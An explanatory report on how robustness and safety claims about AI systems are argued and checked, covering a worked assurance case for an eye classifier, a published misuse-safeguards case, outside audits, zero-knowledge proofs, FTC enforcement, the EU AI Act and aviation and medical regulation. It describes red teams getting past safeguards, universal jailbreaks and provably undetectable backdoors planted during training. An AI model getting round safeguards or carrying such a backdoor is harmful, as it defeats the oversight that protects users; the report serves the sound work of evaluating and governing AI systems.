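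| Unflagged errors affect at most 5% of patients | 1,000 random patients per clinic, graded by two specialists | 30 errors at the worst clinic | Both specialists may make the same mistake |
| The next six months will resemble the past year | Camera inventory; 50 more patients graded per clinic each month | Not yet known | A small change takes months to notice |
| The system flags photographs outside the tested range | 300 photographs of each of five unfamiliar kinds | 285 flagged for the worst kind | There may be a sixth kind |
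| Staff review flagged photographs | 59 unannounced test alerts | Staff reviewed all 59 | Attention may fade |
| Nobody tampers with the photographs | Security test and access logs | The testers found no way in | Other testers might find one |

Thirty errors in 1,000 is 3%, but a clinic's true error rate could be higher if its sample happened to contain few errors, and with 12 clinics this is more likely to happen at least once. Allowing for that, the upper limit for the worst clinic is about 4.7%, with 95% confidence for all 12 together. The same calculation for the five unfamiliar kinds of photograph gives an upper limit of about 9% on the share that the system fails to flag. Staff reviewed all 59 alerts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share they ignore. An unfamiliar photograph goes unreviewed only if the system misses it or staff ignore the alert. These two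 limits add up to about 14%, so staff should review at least 86% of unfamiliar photographs.

Each of these three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is up to a 15% chance that at least one is wrong. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the whole case needs larger samples. The other sub-claims have no comparable number, because nobody can calculate the probability that a security tester overlooked something.

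The alert for unfamiliar photographs is the weakest part of the case. The developer sampled patients at random but chose the five unfamiliar kinds of photograph, perhaps including dim lighting and a third camera model, so the table doesn't support a figure of 86% for kinds that weren't tested. The developer should either limit the second half of the claim to the five listed kinds or argue that other kinds would be at least as unusual by the detector's measure.

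Monthly grading partly makes up for this. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, the system doesn't flag its photographs, and 30% of the answers are wrong. A rule to investigate after six errors among the 50 graded patients would almost certainly catch this in the first month. But by then, a clinic with 200 patients a month would have given about 60 of them a wrong answer. If the error rate rose only to 10%, the rule would have a 38% chance of catching it each month. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that most assurance cases with numerical targets rely mainly on statistical testing, and proposes a structure that also includes evidence from operation.

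The list of doubts would also include some that the table leaves out. Clinics may delete unreadable photographs, so a sample from the photo archive would make performance look better than it is. The developer can address this by sampling from the appointment list and counting a missing photograph as an error. A new medical guideline could change which patients need a specialist, and the alert can't detect that. That doubt stays open, so someone at Northfield has to watch for new guidelines.

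The case includes no attack tests or certificates because it relies on the assumption that nobody alters the photographs. If Northfield let patients send in photographs from home, that assumption would be much harder to defend, and the developer would need a threat model and attack results.

### A published case about misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case that depends on resistance to attack. It concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold. Three sub-claims support it: the assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices in one particular way; the safeguards and the developer's responses keep that risk low; and the safeguards stay in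 place.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and replies, identity checks and account bans. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the accounts the system would have banned. Members should be more skilled than a typical novice and own no shares in the developer.

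Clymer and colleagues then convert time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, T the time a novice is willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then

risk = a · D · E[ p(T) ]

Safeguards lower p(t) by making the same progress take longer. Suppose half of novices give up after 30 days and half after 100. With an unprotected assistant, the first group has a 2% chance of success and the second 10%, for an average of 6%. If getting past the safeguards doubles the time needed, the groups make only 15 and 50 days' worth of progress, which lowers their chances to, say, 0.5% and 4%, for an average of 2.25%. If the average without an assistant would be 1.5%, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 4.5 percentage points to 0.75.

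These figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the method is to its inputs. If the chance without an assistant were 1% instead of 1.5%, the protected assistant's contribution would be 1.25 percentage points, two thirds higher. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. Experts judge most of the other inputs, including whether the test requests are representative.

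Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who promises to respond within one month has time to act. This wouldn't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which they leave as an open problem.

The case covers the sub-claim that safeguards stay in place only briefly and supports it mainly with the developer's own commitments. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded its own verdict from February. This incident suggests that the sub-claim needs more support, because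 classifiers can't block anything in traffic that never reaches them, however well they resist jailbreaks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers co-wrote the case, calls it one possible path in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and expects developers to adapt it. The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* contains five principles and a template for testing safeguards.

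A developer can avoid relying on safeguards by arguing that the model couldn't do serious harm even without them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument fails once a model is capable of such harm. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the case must then rely on measures that prevent misuse.

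### Do safety cases help?

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. They point out that Goemans and colleagues attach evidence to a claim without arguing why it supports the claim. More broadly, they object that AI safety cases focus on whether tests of a finished model find problems. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. For a classifier, this would mean including decisions about training data and architecture in the case.

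Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries instead that people who set out to argue that a model is safe may reason toward that conclusion. Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by clarifying the thinking of the researchers who write them, but doubts that publishing them is worth the work. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* collects both views. It also quotes an assessment that safety cases have little empirical evidence behind them, although practitioners mostly think they work.

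One remedy for motivated reasoning is to have someone else argue the opposite. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about the training of its most advanced models, though *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run.

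Outside reviewers can also reject an argument. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. That claim was not about robustness, but a robustness case can fail in the same way, with accurate evidence that is too weak to support its claim.

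### What an outsider needs

An outsider first has to know which system they are testing. For a downloaded model, they can compare a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a model behind an online service, they have only a name, and the developer may change the model or its filters without changing the name. The developer should at least freeze a version during the test and record its settings.

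An outsider who can only query the model can measure its average accuracy on their own data and try attacks that work by trial and error. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, successful attacks of this kind typically took dozens of queries, so an outsider limited to ten per target could easily have missed them. Attacks that use gradients require the model's weights. To find out whether the model or a filter around it stops an attack, the outsider also needs to run the model with the filter off, as SecureBio did.

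To prevent contamination, the tester should hide the test data from the developer until the version being tested is final. The developer then can't point out wrong labels beforehand, but the tester can solve this by releasing the data after the test and using new data next time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it a hidden weakness that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. An audit that only queries the model therefore can't rule out sabotage by the developer or a contractor who trained it. Such an audit can still measure how often the model fails on ordinary inputs and find accidental weaknesses. A buyer worried about sabotage needs evidence about who trained the model and how, or has to limit the damage the model could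 do.

Finally, the outsider has to be free to publish. If a developer blocks every unfavorable review, the published ones will all be favorable, however good or bad the system is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose the terms of their review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

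The terms have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information. Critics quoted in the 凤凰网 article still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government oversight.

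### Who picks the tests

A tester who chooses the tests can make a system look better or worse without falsifying anything. These are the common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who picks the tests | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | The developer | Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, 2026 | The developer benefits from a good result |
| Commissioned testing | The tester, within a scope the developer agrees to | The 72-scenario test of Claude Code Auto Mode, 2026 | The tester may want more work from the developer |
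| Unpaid outside review | The reviewer, within the access the developer grants | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | The developer can end the access |
| Government testing | A public body | UK AI Security Institute | In the UK, the developer can decline |
| Bounty | Anyone who takes part | Anthropic's bounties for its biological weapons classifiers, 2026 | Nobody has to test the dull or difficult parts |

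Developers are well placed to test their own systems because they know them best, have the weights and can test every day. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all of its bounty participants together. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11, and declared the goal complete in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. An outsider could check the result by seeing whether the automated system finds the jailbreaks that participants report in the next bounty.

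Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but those in the UK depend on them for access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Two months later, a parliamentary committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Buyers shouldn't assume that the institute has tested every major model, though a missing test isn't evidence that a model is faulty.

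Combining internal, independent and government testing helps because each has different weaknesses. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for all three, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Combining them helps less if everyone runs the same public benchmark, because a gap in the benchmark then affects every result.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Developers often refuse to share model weights because the weights are valuable. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing its weights.

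The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it. The tester then supplies the test inputs and labels. The developer runs the model and writes the whole calculation as a list of equations, such as "this neuron's value equals the sum of these products." The score is correct if the committed weights satisfy every equation.

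Checking the equations one at a time would take as long as running the model, and the tester would have to see the weights. The proof system instead combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere only if all of them hold. The tester checks it at one random point. A polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere can be zero at no more than d points. If d is a million and the tester picks from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false score passes with probability at most

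10⁶ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³³

Further cryptography hides the weights and forces the developer to fix the polynomial before learning the point.

Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 prompts would take about 250 hours, and today's largest models are far bigger than this one. These systems also calculate with whole numbers, so the developer must round the weights first. The model in the proof can therefore behave slightly differently from the one in the product, which matters for the same reason as the rounding errors in certificates.

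The proof covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show that the labels were right, that the test resembled real use, or that the questions were absent from the training data. A developer could test 50 versions and prove only the best score, unless the tester requires the commitment before releasing the inputs. With an attack test, the proven score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Users can't tell whether the service runs the committed model unless the developer also proves that some of the live answers came from it.

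### When a case expires

A case applies to one version of a system under stated conditions. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with the researcher Mariia Bakhtina about a similar limit in computer security. Under the Common Criteria scheme, a laboratory evaluates one version and configuration of a product against security claims that the vendor wrote. Excluding smartcards, about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities that Bakhtina's team matched to approved products became public after approval.

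Retraining or compressing a model voids both its test results and its certificates. Changes outside the model can also void a case. A new camera takes Northfield outside its tested range, and a new tool gives an agent a new way to do harm. A newly published attack can refute the developer's claim to know of no successful attack, even if the product hasn't changed.

The developer doesn't always have to start again. If the new version of a classifier makes an unflagged error, either the old version made one too or the two versions behaved differently. Therefore

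new unflagged errors ≤ old unflagged errors + share of photographs where the versions differ

Suppose Northfield's developer runs both versions on recent photographs and can show that the answers or alerts differ on at most 0.2% of them at every clinic. The error limit then rises from 4.7% to 4.9%, still below 5%, and nobody has to grade new photographs. This shortcut doesn't work against attackers, who can search for the inputs on which the versions differ.

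Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. In Clymer and colleagues' case, the red team keeps working after release. It looks for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets, as a real attacker would, and uses its results to update the risk estimate. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected training runs when a new finding could invalidate the case.

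Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Northfield's developer might learn from a report that the classifier mistakes marks left by a common eye operation for disease. But reports are a poor measure of the failure rate, because people report only the failures they notice. Reports may fall because the system has improved or because staff have stopped filling in the form. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended in 2020 that developers share more information about incidents and that standards bodies write requirements for audit trails. At Northfield, an audit trail would hold each photograph, the software version, the answer and any alert, so an investigator could reconstruct what happened.

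Some failures also take a long time to discover. A patient whom the classifier wrongly sends home may not notice any loss of sight for years, so Northfield could receive no incident reports during the six months and still have exceeded the 5% limit.

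## What laws and technical standards require of such claims

### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and can act against a developer that lacked good evidence when it advertised a claim, even if the claim later proves true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect.

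In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that photographs and videos could not fool the software, that it had no gender or racial bias, and that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for these claims. IntelliVision advertised that the software was trained on millions of faces, but it was trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-generated variants. Quartz reports that the complaint also cited NIST tests in which IntelliVision's algorithms did not rank in the top 100.

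The claim about photographs and videos covers all of them, so a single one that fooled the software would refute it. The FTC alleged only that IntelliVision could not support the claim, not that anyone had fooled the software. A test could have supported a narrower claim. If 300 randomly chosen combinations of photograph, screen and lighting all fail to fool the software, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of such attempts. That limit doesn't apply to a burglar who looks for the best photograph and tries repeatedly.

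The order prohibits IntelliVision from making any claim about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

The Workado case is about distribution shift. Workado sold a tool to distinguish human writing from AI writing, and advertised more than 98% accuracy across all types of text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic text, while its customers mostly submitted marketing material. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the tool was right about 53% of the time. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations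 of Misrepresentations* (2025) adds that the training data consisted of academic abstracts and ChatGPT output, although Workado had advertised that the model was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

Under the order, Workado needs evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making the claim. The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, as Melton reports in *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

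Both companies settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true. The cases also show that advertising law demands little of the product itself. A company would have complied if it had advertised the same tool as "53% accurate on marketing text" or sold it without any claim about accuracy.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

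The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. A new scanner or a citywide blackout is a change in the environment, although the article doesn't mention distribution shift. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", as quoted from activeMind.legal's copy of the text.

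The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how robust a system must be. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptable thresholds. A developer can't learn from it whether 5% unflagged errors is acceptable for an eye classifier, or which perturbation budget an image classifier should withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also finds shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the terms researchers use.

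Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. A hospital should therefore be able to read which conditions the tests covered, even though the law doesn't tell the developer which conditions to choose.

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, developers check their own systems and sign a declaration. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess systems that recognize faces from a distance, unless the developer has fully applied the official European standards. If a product already needs outside approval, the organization that assesses it also assesses its AI. National authorities can inspect systems once they are on the market. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,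 whichever is higher.

These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

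### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluate the model against it, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or further training by an attacker. They must also bring in independent evaluators, though the code allows exceptions.

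The code doesn't define "sufficiently" with an attack success rate or a number of attempts. The developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, much as in an assurance case. Signing the code also carries less legal weight than following an official standard, because only harmonized standards create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

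### Standards in late 2026

A harmonized standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. If a developer follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement. These standards are therefore the natural place to define "appropriate".

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional shortcut. If national members support a draft at the comment stage, the organizations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A year later, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published.

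Work on a separate robustness standard has barely started. Robustness was originally going to be covered with accuracy in Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. The project page for Part 2 at DIN, the German standards institute, is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency. Robustness is now Part 5, which began on August 4, 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

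Work on cybersecurity is further along. In May 2026 CEN/CLC/JTC 21 released a draft for comment, *Artificial intelligence*, with publication planned for January 2027. Under its chapter on testing, developers identify the relevant attacks, design tests for them and state what they assume the attacker knows. The chapter also has a clause on acceptance criteria. But the draft's introduction disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks, and the draft lets developers substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in writing. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but does not specify the perturbation's size or the norm used to measure it.

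The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 describes how to use formal methods, such as the verifiers discussed earlier. Tamponi and colleagues expect a planned Part 3 to cover attacks and distribution shift. They also report that Part 1 describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no system could meet that definition, since an image classifier cannot identify objects from a camera in complete darkness.

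NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. A developer can use this taxonomy to write a threat model and check it for missing attacks, but the document contains no test that a system can pass or fail.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Numerical threshold for robustness |
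|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | None |
| European robustness standard | Begun in August 2026 | None in force |
| European cybersecurity standard | Draft | None in force |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published | None |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary, published | None |

None of these laws or technical standards specifies a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate.

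### Aviation

Aviation and medical regulators approved products in advance long before machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed turning the approach into formal rules in November 2025. The guidance covers models that stop learning before approval, so an aircraft can't adapt its model in flight.

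For distribution shift, EASA starts from the operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, with a range for each. For a camera that finds runways, these might include the time of day, visibility, approach angle and type of runway. The developer must show that the data cover the whole domain, including combinations of conditions, and that the model performs well on data kept out of training. The system must also monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain. After approval, the developer continues to collect operational data and checks them against the original safety assessment.

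EASA treats stability as a separate property. A model F is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ < ε

Here ε limits the change in output, and δ limits the change in input. The developer chooses both and has to verify stability across the whole domain. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish this for every x, so EASA lists formal methods among the possible evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined the use of these methods on a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. The guidance also asks for tests in adverse conditions, such as rare combinations of inputs and, where relevant, attacks.

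Aviation's numerical limits, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, apply to failures of the aircraft's functions. Developers of ordinary flight software must follow stricter processes when a failure could have worse consequences, but they don't have to demonstrate that rate by testing. EASA extends this approach to machine learning, but a record of careful development is weaker evidence for a neural network, because engineers can't trace each part of its behavior back to a requirement.

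### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on measured performance in patients. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs without a doctor reading them. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Under criteria set beforehand, it had to detect at least 85% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

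This threshold is fixed, but it applies to only one product and use. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true rate is above 85%. Both figures exclude the patients the system could not grade, about 4% of the total.

To address distribution shift, the FDA wants test data from several clinical sites that represent the intended patients, with separate results for relevant subgroups. Its January 2025 draft guidance also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. The usual evidence for stability is a repeatability study, in which staff examine the same patients several times with different operators and machines and count how often the answer changes. This measures ordinary variation between examinations, whereas EASA's definition of stability covers every small change to the input, including changes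 that no camera would produce. The FDA draft also lists attacks with deceptive inputs among the security risks to address, but again sets no pass mark.

The FDA and EASA differ most in how they treat updates. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Guidance from December 2024 describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a change without a new application only if the change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests.

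Suppose the maker of an eye classifier plans to support a new camera. The plan could require testing the classifier on 200 new patients with the disease, with a lower 95% confidence limit above 85% for the share detected. If the classifier detects 180 of them, the limit is about 86% and the update passes. If it detects 175, the limit is about 83% and the update fails, even though the measured rate is 87.5%. The plan makes retraining much cheaper for the manufacturer, but only for changes anticipated in advance. It would not cover an unlisted camera or a new definition of the disease.

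### Fixed thresholds or documented arguments

Regulators could set one threshold for every developer, or let each developer argue that its own evidence is good enough. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, lets buyers compare products, and stops developers from choosing a pass mark after seeing their results. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague requirements invite superficial compliance and leave developers with the burden of interpreting them.

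Tamponi and colleagues reject a single set of tests for all systems. For example, researchers tested a kidney cancer image classifier mainly with adversarial attacks, but tested a similarly designed tuberculosis classifier by moving it from Chinese to American X-rays. A threshold for resisting attacks would not measure the tuberculosis classifier's main risk, which is distribution shift. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that lead to specific ones for each field, plus a shared collection of tests that developers and standards bodies keep up to date. The Commission's research center prefers a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

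Thresholds for accuracy under attack are also problematic because the score depends on the attack used. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense would have passed a rule requiring 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, although it kept little accuracy under an attack designed to defeat it. If a rule required 50% accuracy under every possible attack, a developer would need a proof to show compliance, and for many systems nobody can supply one.

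Documented arguments can take new attacks into account, but their quality depends on who writes and reviews them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had such an argument, called a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

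Under the medical approach, the developer proposes and defends a pass mark, and the regulator agrees to it before the test. This works well for distribution shift, where a random sample of patients can show whether a system meets the mark. For attacks, the agreement would also have to specify the threat model, how much effort testers put in, and a date for retesting with newer attacks. The draft European cybersecurity standard already includes assumptions about the attacker and events that trigger new tests. But under the AI Act, developers will choose many of the pass marks for robustness themselves, because a developer that signs its own declaration has no regulator to agree them with.
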